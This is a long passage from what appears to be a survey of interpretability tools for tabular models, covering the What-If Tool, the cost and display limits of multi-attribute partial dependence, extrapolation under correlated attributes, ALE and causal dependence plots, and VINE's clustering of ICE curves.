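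The choice of norm affects whether the result differs in few attributes or many. In this made-up example, a bank's model has refused a loan to a 40-year-old woman who works 40 hours a week, and the data contain two people whose loans it approved. Age and hours both have a standard deviation of 12. Two-thirds of the people in the data are men, so the probability that two people chosen at random have the same sex is 0.56.

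| | Refused | Ben | Distance to Ben | Ana | Distance to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 34 | 0.50 | 40 | 0 |
| Hours per week | 40 | 52 | 1.00 | 58 | 1.50 |
| Sex | Woman | Man | 0.56 | Woman | 0 |
| Total, L¹ | | | 2.06 | | 1.50 |
| Total, L² | | | 1.25 | | 1.50 |

With the default L¹ norm, the nearest counterfactual is Ana, who differs in one attribute, while the L² norm selects Ben, who differs in all three. Wexler and colleagues made L¹ the default because non-experts find it more intuitive.

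Because the search compares whole records, it can find combinations that one-attribute curves miss. If predictions above zero count as positive in the small example, the nearest counterfactual for case A is case D, which differs in both x and y. The analyst still has to edit the record to find out whether both differences are necessary. The search also depends on the data containing a suitable case. Later tools, such as the one in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2020), instead start from a desired prediction and work out the changes that would produce it.

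### Several correlated attributes

The tool also lets an analyst slice the cases by one attribute or by a combination of two, such as sex and race, and compare the model's accuracy and types of error in each group. Wexler and colleagues call this intersectional analysis. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that three commercial image classifiers performed worst on women with darker skin, a weakness that separate figures for sex and skin colour would have understated. In the display of dots, an analyst can sort the cases into bins by two attributes, draw a scatterplot of two more within each bin, and use colour for a fifth.

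Wexler and colleagues use this to distinguish the What-If Tool from Prospector. They write that Prospector "relies on the orthogonality of input features", while their tool supports analyzing multiple attributes that may be correlated or confounded. Orthogonality here presumably means that the attributes are uncorrelated.

The criticism is fair to Prospector's curves, but the What-If Tool calculates its curves the same way. PAIR describes the local plots as "assuming no change to other feature values", and Google Cloud's *Introducing the What-If Tool for Cloud AI Platform models* describes them as showing the effect of changing each attribute individually. Angelini and colleagues also list the tool among those that consider only first-order partial dependence. Both systems let users edit a record freely, since Prospector's users could move as many markers as they liked. In both, an edited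 record can combine values that never occur together in real life.

The claim is true of slicing and of the nearest counterfactual. Both use real cases, so the attributes appear in combinations found in the data. But neither isolates the effect of an attribute. If a model predicts lower incomes for young women than for other groups, a slice will show the gap but not whether it comes from age, sex or something else that differs between the groups, such as hours worked. To see how two attributes jointly affect a prediction over their whole ranges, an analyst would have to edit one, look at the local curve for the other, and repeat for each value of interest.

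### Reported uses

Wexler and colleagues developed the tool over 15 months, with feedback from four teams and eight individuals at Google who tried an early version on their own models. After the release, they held a workshop for five novices and another for more than 70 people at Harvard. At first, moving a decision threshold immediately rearranged all the dots. Users found the constant movement confusing, so the designers replaced the dots on that screen with tables and charts of the model's errors.

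They report three cases in which the tool was useful, but they did not measure whether people understood models better with it than without it.

A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 cases and a model that was already in use. The local curve for one attribute was flat for every case the researcher looked at, although the attribute should have mattered a lot. A bug had kept the attribute from reaching the model in service. The local plots were important because a flat global curve would have been ambiguous.

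A software engineer found a data bug without using partial dependence, by comparing two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier measurement. One version almost always gave higher predictions, and a plot of the training data showed that the bug had swapped the first and last measurements. The engineer had not suspected a bug because the same faulty code had prepared the test data and the error figures looked reasonable.

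A group of MIT students drew a sample from more than 150,000 records of Boston police stops between 2011 and 2015, and trained a linear classifier to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. For many cases, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer. The students concluded that the officer was the most important attribute, ahead of age, gender and race.

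The way the tool measures distance makes this conclusion doubtful. If 500 officers each made the same number of stops, two random stops would involve the same officer with a probability of 0.002. Assuming the tool treated the officer as a category, a different officer would therefore add only 0.002 to the distance. If nine in ten of the people stopped were men, a difference in sex would add 0.82, about 400 times as much. The search would thus favour counterfactuals with a different officer, even if other attributes had larger effects on the prediction. The students did find that changing the officer could change the model's prediction, but for a linear classifier, the weights would have been a better guide to which attribute mattered most.

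The bugs are stronger evidence because the researcher and the engineer could confirm them in the code. But the designers selected both success stories, which don't show how often people using the tool reach a wrong conclusion or none.

### The What-If Tool in 2026

The tool is still available, but PAIR has not released a new version for five years. RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* dates version 1.8.1 to 12 October 2021, and PyPI's *witwidget*, the download page for the notebook version, still listed it as the current release in November 2026. As of May 2025, ecosyste.ms listed the code repository's last update as September 2024. PAIR has not archived the repository, but it has archived Facets, the visualization project on which parts of the tool are based.

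The team's newer Learning Interpretability Tool began as a tool for language models. Wang (2022), in *LIT v0.5 Release*, announced a table for tabular data that uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the attributes that contributed to it. Version 1.3, released in October 2024 according to SourceForge (2024), focused on debugging the prompts people give to large language models such as Gemini and Llama. The tool's home page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, describes the support for tabular data as preliminary and refers users with general-purpose models to the What-If Tool.

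## Why the tools stop at one attribute

Friedman defined partial dependence for any number of attributes, yet Prospector, iForest and the What-If Tool all draw it for one at a time. Angelini and colleagues list four issues that hinder the analysis of partial dependence:

- Visual interpretation: no display of three or more attributes works well.
- Aggregation: an average can hide opposite effects in different groups of cases.
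- Inaccuracy: the results can mislead when attributes correlate or when the grid misses something.
- Computability: the possible combinations of attributes and values soon become too numerous to test.

The main obstacles to varying more than one attribute are computing the results and interpreting them visually. Aggregation, however, gives designers a reason to vary more attributes.

### The number of predictions

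Suppose a table has m attributes and n cases, and the grid for each attribute has k values. The number of ways to choose p attributes out of m is C(m, p). Each choice has kᵖ combinations of grid values, and the model has to make n predictions for each combination. Computing every partial dependence of order p therefore takes

C(m, p) × kᵖ × n predictions.

The table gives the results for 8 attributes, 20 grid values and 1,000 cases.

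| Order | Sets of attributes | Combinations per set | Predictions | Time at 300,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 160,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 28 | 400 | 11.2 million | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 56 | 8,000 | 448 million | 25 minutes |
| 4 | 70 | 160,000 | 11.2 billion | 10 hours |

Covering all eight orders would take about 38 trillion predictions, or four years at the same speed.

The speed is realistic for a moderately large model on ordinary hardware. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) timed scikit-learn on a model of Californian house prices with 100 trees, 8 attributes and 16,512 cases. With five grid values per attribute, all the first-order curves took 2.3 seconds and all the pairs took 36.8 seconds. The formula gives 660,480 predictions for the curves and 11.6 million for the pairs, so scikit-learn made about 300,000 predictions a second in both runs.

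Angelini and colleagues measured a similar total. Their diabetes model also had eight attributes, and computing all the partial dependences up to the third order with 20 grid values took 32 minutes. They cut this to 2 minutes by computing only 13 of the 28 pairs and 2 of the 56 triples.

### What a slider requires

A control that the user drags has to respond almost at once. UX Tigers, a website about interface design, puts the limit at 0.1 seconds, beyond which the result no longer feels like the user's own doing. Web Performance Calendar quotes a 2017 experiment by Forch, Franke and colleagues in which the shortest delay that people could detect when using a mouse ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. When Liu and Heer (2014) added half a second to each response in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, users did less, looked at less of the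 data, and made observations and formed hypotheses at a lower rate.

At 300,000 predictions a second, a tool can make 30,000 in 0.1 seconds, less than a fifth of what the first-order curves in the table require. But dragging a marker in Prospector changes only one patient's record, so the averages over all the cases stay the same. The tool needs to recompute only that patient's ICE curves, which takes 8 × 20 = 160 predictions. Even heatmaps of all 28 pairs for the patient would take only 11,200. With eight attributes, computing time does not explain why the bars for a single patient stop at one attribute.

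Perer mentions tens of thousands of attributes. With 10,000, the bars take 200,000 predictions per patient, while all the pairs take 20 billion, which takes about 18 hours. Angelini and colleagues link Prospector's restriction to one attribute to this computing time, which would make the tool too slow to be interactive.

### Sampling, precomputing and faster algorithms

An analyst can reduce the computation by using fewer cases or a coarser grid. Using a random sample of 100 cases out of 1,000 cuts the number of predictions to a tenth but roughly triples the sampling error of each average. Halving the grid to 10 values per attribute cuts the number of predictions by a factor of four for pairs and eight for triples. With both changes, all the pairs in the table would take about a second and all the triples about 19 seconds.

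A coarse grid can miss part of the curve, though, such as the dip in the What-If Tool's capital gains example. When Wettenstein and colleagues plotted the effect of transaction amounts in a tree-based fraud-detection model, even 100 equally spaced values did not reproduce all the jumps in the curve. A grid of the model's 66 split points for that attribute reproduced the curve exactly.

Precomputing avoids this loss of detail. The averages depend only on the model, the data and the grid, so a tool can calculate them overnight and then display them instantly. They take up little space, with 11,200 numbers for all the pairs in the table and 448,000 for all the triples. If the tool also stores the predictions for every case, it can average them over any subgroup the analyst selects. It cannot precompute predictions for a made-up patient, because they depend on values the user has yet to set.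 If someone retrains the model, the tool has to repeat the whole calculation.

For tree models, better algorithms avoid most of the predictions. In the tests on house prices, scikit-learn's version of Friedman's shortcut, which doesn't go back to the data, computed partial dependence for all 28 pairs of attributes in 0.12 seconds. But the shortcut is an approximation, and Wettenstein and colleagues report that it can produce different curves for two trees that make identical predictions.

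*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) presents FastPD, an algorithm that works from the data and avoids this problem. It first goes through the cases and records, for each endpoint of a tree, how many meet the conditions on the attributes that will not vary. It can then calculate the partial dependence for any combination of grid values without going back to the cases.

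In the small example, x + y + xy, the model written as a tree predicts −1 if y is −1. If y is 1, it predicts −1 when x is −1 and 3 when x is 1. Half of the cases have each value of y. Once the algorithm has recorded this, it can calculate the partial dependence at x = 1 as ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1, without running the model on any case. The amount of computation in FastPD grows with the number of cases plus the number of grid combinations, while in the standard method it grows with the product of the two. For one heatmap in the table above, with 1,000 cases and 400 combinations, the sum is 1,400 and the product is 400,000.

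Wettenstein and colleagues' algorithm, Woodelf++, is even faster on large data sets. The table shows their timings with five grid values per attribute. The fraud data have 397 attributes and 472,432 cases.

| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud data, all single attributes | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Fraud data, all 78,606 pairs | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |
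| House prices, all single attributes | 2.3 seconds | not reported | 1.7 seconds |
| House prices, all 28 pairs | 36.8 seconds | not reported | 3.0 seconds |

Three seconds is still too slow for a slider, but it is fast enough for a tool to compute every pair when the analyst loads a model. The running time roughly doubles with each extra level of tree depth. For all the pairs in the fraud data, it rose from 13 seconds at depth six to more than seven minutes at depth ten.

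Wettenstein and colleagues also went beyond pairs. For every case in the fraud data, they calculated interaction values for sets of attributes of every size. An interaction value is the part of a joint effect that smaller sets of attributes do not account for. The calculation took less than five minutes, whereas FastPD would have taken an estimated 2.9 million years. The work is limited because a tree six levels deep can combine at most six attributes on any path, and the calculation uses only the values that each case has, not a full grid. Even so, storing all the results would have taken 125 gigabytes, so they kept only averages.

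With tree models, the amount of computation is no longer a good reason to ignore pairs. *Function Trees* (2024) describes another type of model with a similar advantage, in which the partial dependence on any set of attributes is a weighted sum of functions the model already contains. For a neural network or any other model that an analyst can examine only through its predictions, the formula still applies in full.

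### Two axes on a screen

Many line charts of single attributes can fit on one screen, and coloured strips like Prospector's can be even thinner than these charts because their height doesn't encode anything. Angelini and colleagues estimate that their display, which is built from such strips, can fit up to 40 attributes on a 4k monitor, leaving aside people's cognitive limits. They prefer strips to lines in small charts because a line's apparent steepness depends on the chart's proportions, and because a continuous line hides how few values the tool has tested.

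A heatmap needs both axes for attributes, so it can't shrink to a strip. It also has no free space along a shared axis for a histogram, so the tool has to show the distribution of cases on the heatmap itself. These are inconveniences more than barriers with eight attributes, whose 28 pairs fit on a large screen as small heatmaps, but forty attributes make 780 pairs.

A display of three attributes needs a third axis, but in a drawing of a cube, the cells at the front hide those behind them. Drawing a separate heatmap for each slice, as Greenwell's package does, avoids that problem. With one slice per grid value, though, a single set of three attributes needs 20 heatmaps, and all 56 sets in the eight-attribute example need 1,120. Averaging over one of the three attributes gives an ordinary heatmap, but it no longer shows that attribute's effect. Angelini and colleagues know of no technique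 for three or more attributes that scales well enough, and no standard display has emerged.

Moving from one attribute to two also makes it harder to check the average. ICE curves allow this check because hundreds of thin lines fit on one chart. With two attributes, each case has a surface instead of a line, and surfaces drawn together cover one another. The ICE plots in scikit-learn support only one attribute.

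### Averages and thin data at higher orders

The loss of this check matters because a heatmap is also an average. Suppose a model predicts the product xyz, where each attribute is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. All three line charts are flat and all three heatmaps are a single colour, although every attribute affects every prediction. Varying more attributes solves the problem of aggregation only if the chosen set includes all those that interact.

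Plotting more attributes also spreads the data more thinly. If 1,000 cases are distributed evenly over a grid of 20 values, each value has 50 cases. A heatmap of two attributes has 400 cells, with an average of 2.5 cases each, and three attributes give 8,000 cells, or one case for every eight. Real data are uneven, and correlation between attributes leaves even more cells empty. The model still makes predictions for empty cells, but has learned little about them. In their diabetes example, Angelini and colleagues found an apparent influence of glucose and insulin across part of the heatmap for pregnancies and blood pressure, then discounted much of it because most of that area contained few patients or none. Faster computers and better displays do not solve this problem, because only more data or a coarser grid would put more cases in each cell.

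### How many plots a person can compare

To compare two plots, an analyst has to remember something about one while looking at the other. Angelini and colleagues argue that people can analyse partial dependence for about three to seven objects at a time, citing Sørensen and Kyllingsbæk's *Short-term storage capacity for visual objects depends on expertise* (2012). As that title suggests, practised analysts may manage more than beginners.

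Eight line charts already exceed that range, and 28 heatmaps exceed it several times over. But the limit applies to the number of plots, however many attributes each one shows, so someone who studies three well-chosen heatmaps stays within it. Single-attribute tools also produce too many plots when there are dozens of attributes, and they deal with this by sorting and filtering. *PDPilot*, for example, shows a page of 12 charts next to controls for selecting attributes by name, type or the shape of their curves. Prospector's rankings serve the same purpose. Pairs are harder to sort through because there are many more of them, and a ranking of single attributes may put the members of an important pair near the bottom.

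### The case for one attribute

In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar recommends a maximum of two attributes because paper and screens are flat and people cannot imagine more than three dimensions. He notes that partial dependence can still be computed for more attributes. In his experience, lay people quickly understand the basic idea. If the attribute does not correlate with the others, the curve correctly shows its average effect.

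Designers of tools for clinicians have often settled on one attribute. In 2020, Kwon and colleagues published a tool for diagnosing risk from health records. Angelini and colleagues attribute its focus on single attributes to the need to demand less of medical staff than of machine-learning specialists. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing the curve for a laboratory test or vital sign directly above a chart of how many patients have each value. The two charts can share an axis because they show only one attribute, and health professionals can use them to judge whether the curve is reliable or has been distorted, for instance by the treatment of missing data, as in Prospector's glucose valley.

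There is some evidence that a second attribute makes the task harder. Of the 11 researchers in a study by Angelini and colleagues, seven found first-order plots easy to work with, and only one found second-order plots easy. However, an easily read plot can still mislead, as the straight line for x in the small example does. Plotting one attribute at a time is sound when interactions are weak, but the analyst has to check that by some other means. Molnar suggests weakening interactions by changing the model, for example by using shallower trees. Gamut went further and accepted only models without interactions.

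Friedman's definition covers any number of attributes, so these limits come from machines, screens and people rather than the mathematics. Computing limits have eased the most. For tree models, a computer can now calculate partial dependence for every pair of attributes in a large table in seconds. Screens still have two axes, and people can still compare only a few plots at once. A tool can work within those limits for pairs if it finds the few worth showing as heatmaps. For three or more attributes, it also needs a new kind of plot.

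## Correlated attributes and the impossible cases that single changes create

Inaccuracy, one of the four issues that Angelini and colleagues list, arises largely from the impossible cases that partial dependence creates when attributes correlate. For example, setting everyone's age to 20 in a table of motor insurance customers produces 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 40 years. Predictions for these impossible customers count as much in the average as predictions for real ones.

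Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes two objections to such cases. One is that they are absurd, like Molnar's example of a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kilograms. The other, which Grömping considers more important, is that the model must predict for combinations that never occur in the training data, even if they make sense. A linear model can extend its formula to such combinations, and will predict well if the formula is correct, but a flexible model such as a random forest has no formula to extend.

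Ordinary accuracy measures do not reveal the problem, because they use real cases. Grömping simulated 2,000 cases with two attributes that had a correlation of −0.9, and trained two differently configured random forests on them. Both had an R² of 95.3%. Since the data came from a known formula, Grömping could check the predictions over a full grid, including the corners that had no cases. There the mean squared error was 336 for one forest and 133 for the other, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form. With uncorrelated attributes, the forests' errors were 84 and 32.

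### Two nearly equal attributes

Suppose that x and y are nearly equal in every case and that the true outcome is x + y. A flexible model correctly predicts x + y where x and y differ by no more than 1, but predicts 2y everywhere else. No training case contradicts the 2y rule, because x and y are never that far apart. The table shows three cases and a grid of four values for x. Parentheses mark predictions for combinations where x and y differ by more than 1.

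| Case | x | y | x set to 0 | x set to 2 | x set to 4 | x set to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | (2) | (2) |
| B | 2.9 | 3 | (6) | 5 | 7 | (6) |
| C | 4.9 | 5 | (10) | (10) | 9 | 11 |
| Average | | | 5.67 | 6 | 6 | 6.33 |

Raising x from 0 to 6 should add 6 to the prediction, but the partial dependence in the bottom row rises by only 0.67 because half of the predictions are for combinations that do not occur. From this small rise, an analyst would conclude that x hardly matters.

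Averaging the predictions for unaltered cases near each value of x avoids impossible cases, but it mixes the effect of x with that of y, which rises along with x. The predictions for A, B and C are 2.2, 5.9 and 9.9, so they rise by about 2 for each unit of x, twice the true effect. Friedman rejected this kind of plot in 2001.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a method that avoids both errors by averaging changes in the prediction over short distances. Apley and Zhu (2020) later published it in a journal under the same title. They call the results accumulated local effects (ALE), and calculate them for one attribute as follows:

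1. Divide the attribute's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. Make two copies of each case, one with the attribute at the lower end of the case's interval and one with it at the upper end. Leave the other attributes unchanged.
3. Run the model on both copies and subtract the lower prediction from the upper one.
4. Average these differences within each interval.
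5. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean over the cases is zero.

Let the intervals run between the points z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, and let rᵢ be the values of case i for the other attributes. The average difference in interval k is

Dₖ = the average of f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ) over the cases i in interval k

and the curve at the end of interval m is

ALE(zₘ) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ − constant

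In the example, the intervals 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6 contain one case each. The difference is 3 − 1 = 2 for A, 7 − 5 = 2 for B and 11 − 9 = 2 for C. Adding these differences gives 0, 2, 4 and 6 at the four grid values, and centring the curve gives −4, −2, 0 and 2. The centred curve rises by 6, as it should. No copy goes beyond the edge of its own interval, so the method uses none of the predictions in parentheses. Both copies of a case have the same y, so the subtraction also removes the part of the prediction that comes from y alone.

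Apley tested the method on 200 simulated cases with two nearly equal attributes, where the outcome was the first attribute plus the square of the second. A decision tree with 100 endpoints fitted the data well. The first attribute's partial dependence was much too high at low values, because the tree badly overestimated the outcome in a corner with no data. The ALE curves were close to the true line and the true parabola. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 new data sets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

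ALE also requires fewer predictions than partial dependence. A curve takes two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, and a plot of two attributes takes four. For the table of 8 attributes and 1,000 cases in the previous section, all 28 pairs would take 112,000 predictions instead of 11.2 million. On census records of 30,162 people, with a model of 6,000 trees, Apley computed an ALE plot of two attributes in 15 seconds and the corresponding partial dependence plot in 35 minutes, even though the partial dependence plot used a coarser grid. The two plots were nearly identical, so partial dependence is not always distorted on real data.

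A two-attribute ALE plot is easy to misread because it shows only the interaction, with the separate effect of each attribute subtracted. In the census example, the values for 75-year-olds fall by 0.5 in log odds as weekly working hours go from 35 to 80, which looks as if longer hours reduce their chance of a high income. Adding back the separate effect of hours turns the fall into a rise of about 0.6.

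*Interpretable Machine Learning* helped popularize ALE. Grömping quotes Molnar, in the 2019 edition, as preferring ALE to partial dependence in most situations because attributes usually correlate to some extent. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) extends ALE to statistical inference and cites variants such as RHALE, which accounts for effects that differ between cases.

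### What ALE does with interactions

Each section of an ALE curve comes from a different group of cases. When attributes correlate, these groups also differ in their other attributes, which can change the curve's slope if the attributes interact. Grömping shows this with the formula 200 + x − 0.5y + 0.1xy, where x averages 10 and y averages 50. The partial dependence on y is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, whatever the correlation between x and y. The ALE curve is the same line only if they are uncorrelated. With a correlation of −0.9, its slope falls from 0.86 at y = 40 to 0.14 at y = 60. With a correlation of 0.9, the slope rises from 0.14 to 0.86 over the same range.

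Grömping considers ALE plots defective because they show part of the interaction as an effect of y alone. Apley had noticed the same behaviour in the simpler model xy and defended it. If x and y have averages of zero and a strong positive correlation, most cases with a positive x also have a positive y, so raising x mostly raises their predictions. For cases with a negative x, raising x mostly lowers the prediction. The ALE curve is therefore U-shaped, while the partial dependence is flat.

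Both curves are correct, but partial dependence gives the average effect over all the cases, while ALE gives the effect at each value for the cases near it. An analyst should therefore not read an ALE curve from left to right as the path of a single case. Apley calls the dispute largely academic, because nobody should interpret a one-attribute curve on its own when interactions are strong. This is fair advice, but people using a one-attribute tool may have no other curve to look at and may not know that the interaction exists.

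Grömping's own simulations do not clearly favour partial dependence for flexible models. For the forest with a mean squared error of 336, the partial dependence curve was almost flat. The ALE curve rose at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range, where most cases were, but declined slightly elsewhere.

### Stratified plots

Grömping recommends keeping partial dependence but adding the ICE curves, with a dot on each curve to mark the case's actual value. If the dots lie along a narrow band while the curves extend far beyond it, much of the average comes from extrapolation.

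For strongly correlated attributes, Grömping proposes a stratified plot. The analyst groups the cases by the value of a correlated attribute, averages the ICE curves within each group, and draws each average only over the range of the plotted attribute found in that group. The plot then shows several short curves instead of one long one.

Grömping tried this on a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars. Engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90, so the plot for displacement has a separate curve for each fifth of the cars, ranked by horsepower. Predicted miles per gallon fell most steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and was nearly flat among the most powerful.

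This display reduces extrapolation and also shows an interaction. But the analyst has to choose which attribute to group by, and within a group the other attributes can still correlate with the one on the axis. Grömping expects grouping by horsepower to help with this, since more powerful cars also tend to be heavier and have more cylinders.

### Causal dependence plots

Sometimes an analyst wants to know what the model would predict if an attribute really changed, in which case other attributes might change as a result. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, include these knock-on changes. Their first example has three quantities in arbitrary units:

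- school funding = 2 × (parental income)³ + random variation
- graduates' starting salary = funding − (parental income)² + random variation

If parental income rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays the same, salary falls by 0.75. But the higher income also raises funding by 1.75, so salary rises by 1 overall. A partial dependence plot of a model that had learned these relationships perfectly would show the fall of 0.75.

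To draw a causal dependence plot, the analyst supplies a causal model of the inputs that specifies which attributes affect which others and gives an equation for each affected attribute. For every case and grid value, the method sets the chosen attribute, uses the equations to update the attributes that depend on it, and runs the prediction model on the result. Each case keeps its own random variation, so a school with funding 0.1 above the equation's value stays 0.1 above the updated value. Loftus and colleagues call the average of the resulting curves the total dependence.

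The causal model needs only the chosen attribute and the attributes that depend on it, directly or indirectly. It can omit the outcome, because the prediction model supplies that. The chosen attribute need not be an input to the prediction model. For example, an auditor could plot how predictions depend on race even if the prediction model does not use race, as long as it uses attributes that the causal model links to race.

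Ordinary partial dependence is the special case in which the method resets all the dependent attributes to their original values before running the prediction model. Each case's curve is then exactly its ICE curve, and the average of these curves is the partial dependence. Loftus and colleagues prove this and conclude that partial dependence shows the direct effect of an attribute on the prediction, without its indirect effects through other attributes. This is true of the model's output, but not necessarily of the outcome in the real world. In the salary example, a random forest's partial dependence on parental income rose where the true direct effect was negative, presumably because its training data had few cases with high income and low funding.

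The choice of plot can reverse a conclusion on real data too. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins and other molecules in human cells. They then used a published causal diagram to plot how the predicted level of one protein depends on another, PKA. The total dependence curve rose with PKA, while the partial dependence and ALE curves both fell overall.

An incorrect causal model can give a misleading plot, and the correct one is often unknown. Loftus and colleagues used an algorithm to infer the causal diagram for data on breast tumours. The algorithm could not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape, so they compared the plots for the possible diagrams. When several causal models are plausible, the method can draw a band of curves instead of a single curve.

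Even a correct causal model does not remove every impossible case. Raising a driver's age in such a model can also raise the number of years they have held a licence. But changing the years held does not change their age, so the plot for that attribute would still include a 20-year-old with 40 years' experience. The same problem occurs when two attributes correlate because a third affects both, since changing either one leaves the other as it was.

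### Plots that hide discrimination

Predictions for unlikely cases can also make a discriminatory model look fair. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) showed that someone who controls a model can make its partial dependence plot for an attribute nearly flat while leaving almost all of its predictions for real people unchanged. They did this for the driver's age and the vehicle's value in about 100,000 French motor insurance records, and for age and race in 5,836 records from COMPAS, a data set of people screened by the criminal justice system in Florida. Strong correlations were not necessary. In a simulation where each pair of attributes had a correlation of only 0.3, the altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions for real cases.

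This matters because, under guidelines from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, insurers that use tree-based models to set rates are expected to submit plots of how each attribute relates to the prediction. In the demonstration, the regulator cannot inspect the model's code, which is when these plots are most useful.

Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence to certify that a model is fair. They recommend checking how strongly the attributes depend on one another and showing every ICE curve with the average. In their COMPAS example, the full set of curves looked abnormal, but plotting only the 10th and 90th percentile curves showed much less. They suggest using a simpler model, such as an additive one, when it predicts about as well.

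In *When AI Transparency Backfires*, an article for business readers, Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's actual predictions for groups of real customers, for example by age band. The What-If Tool's slices already allow this. In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus also warn that methods that treat a model as a black box have severe limitations for fairness audits.

### Warnings in interactive tools

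Prospector, iForest and Gamut all show the distribution of an attribute alongside its curve. An analyst can see from this which values are rare, but not which combinations of values are rare. In the example with x and y, a histogram of x would show one case in each interval, even though half of the predictions used to compute the curve are for combinations that do not occur.

Xin and colleagues note that equally spaced grid values, the What-If Tool's default for numerical attributes, can make extrapolation worse. Using percentiles instead puts more of the grid values where there are cases, but the tool still combines each value with every case in the table.

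Prospector's greyed-out values address impossible cases more directly, but someone has to specify which values are impossible. On a plot of two attributes, a tool can find empty combinations from the data. Apley blacks out every grid cell that contains no cases, and some later displays of many pairs also mask such regions. The result depends on cell size, since a large cell with a single case in one corner can look well supported throughout.

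### Varying correlated attributes together

Changing correlated attributes together lets an analyst test realistic combinations. If x and y both go from 0 to 6 in the example, the prediction goes from 0 to 12, which is correct. But a full grid also includes the unrealistic combinations. With four values for each attribute, only the four cells on the diagonal have x and y within 1 of each other, so 12 of the 16 cells are unreliable. In the one-attribute table, 6 of the 12 predictions were unreliable. With 20 values per attribute, the diagonal would make up 20 of 400 cells, or 20 of 8,000 for three nearly equal attributes.

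A heatmap at least gives each of these combinations its own cell, which the tool can mask, whereas a line chart mixes reliable and unreliable predictions at every point.

Masking uses only the two attributes on the axes, though, and partial dependence still averages over the rest. In the fuel economy data, weight has a correlation of 0.93 with displacement and 0.86 with horsepower. The cell for small, low-powered engines may contain plenty of real cars, but its average also includes imaginary cars with such an engine and the weight of the heaviest car in the table. To avoid this, the analyst would have to vary weight as well, and probably the number of cylinders, which has a correlation of 0.95 with displacement.

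## One curve split by the other attributes, from 2019

Grömping's stratified plots replace one average with several, each for a group of cases, but the analyst has to choose the attribute that defines the groups. Since 2019, researchers have developed methods that automatically group cases whose ICE curves have similar shapes. These methods still vary one attribute at a time, and the other attributes appear only in the group descriptions, such as "working days" and "weekends".

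In the small example, x + y + xy, the partial dependence of x rises from −1 to 1, although no case behaves that way. Splitting the cases by y gives two lines. The line for cases with y = −1 stays flat at −1, and the line for cases with y = 1 rises from −1 to 3. Each line matches every case it represents. Together they show the same four values as the second-order partial dependence, but on an ordinary line chart.

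### VINE

Britton developed VINE, short for Visual INteraction Effects, as both an algorithm and an interactive display. The algorithm treats each attribute in turn:

1. Compute an ICE curve for every case, and cluster the curves that have similar slopes.
2. For each cluster, train a decision tree with a single split to tell its cases from all the others. The split becomes the cluster's rule, such as "working day = 0".
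3. Merge clusters whose rules use the same attribute and direction and have split values within 5% of each other, as a share of the range.
4. Average the curves in each remaining cluster.

Britton first tried comparing the heights of the curves, but this grouped curves that a person would have kept apart. A measure that allows for horizontal stretching gave good clusters but was too slow. Comparing slopes gave good clusters and was faster. Even so, the method needs the distance between every pair of curves, so doubling the number of cases quadruples the work, and tables of more than 50,000 rows take at least several minutes. (PDPilot also clusters ICE curves, and W4SP, another later tool, sorts them into five groups by trend.)

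VINE merges clusters because nobody knows in advance how many an attribute needs. Some attributes produced five or more distinct patterns, while others produced several clusters with almost the same rule. In Britton's main example, wind speed has no subgroup curves, which implies that VINE also drops some clusters. Britton gives a rule only for merging them.

VINE opens with a small chart for each attribute. Charts appear higher when the attribute has more effect on the average prediction, and further right when the subgroup curves depart more from the average. An attribute that matters little overall but a lot for one subgroup appears at the bottom right. Clicking a chart enlarges it. A black line shows the partial dependence and coloured lines show the subgroups, with thicker lines for larger ones. Clicking a coloured line reveals the ICE curves behind it. Histograms beside the chart shade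 the range of values that defines each subgroup, and a label gives the rule, the number of cases and the rule's accuracy.

The main example is a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The average curve for hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE separates out non-working days, when rentals rise steadily with much weaker peaks, and the analyst does not have to suspect beforehand that working days matter. The average curve for temperature spikes at around 75 degrees. On winter days the spike is higher and comes at a lower temperature, while in the morning and early afternoon rentals stay mostly flat until it gets very hot.

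VINE's finding about the month is less convincing. VINE identified a subgroup of spring days with low predicted rentals from July to December. Britton notes that spring in December is impossible, and suggests checking incoming data for such records or dropping either month or season. But the original data probably had no such records, since VINE creates them itself when it varies the month while keeping the season fixed.

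### The Information Ceiling test

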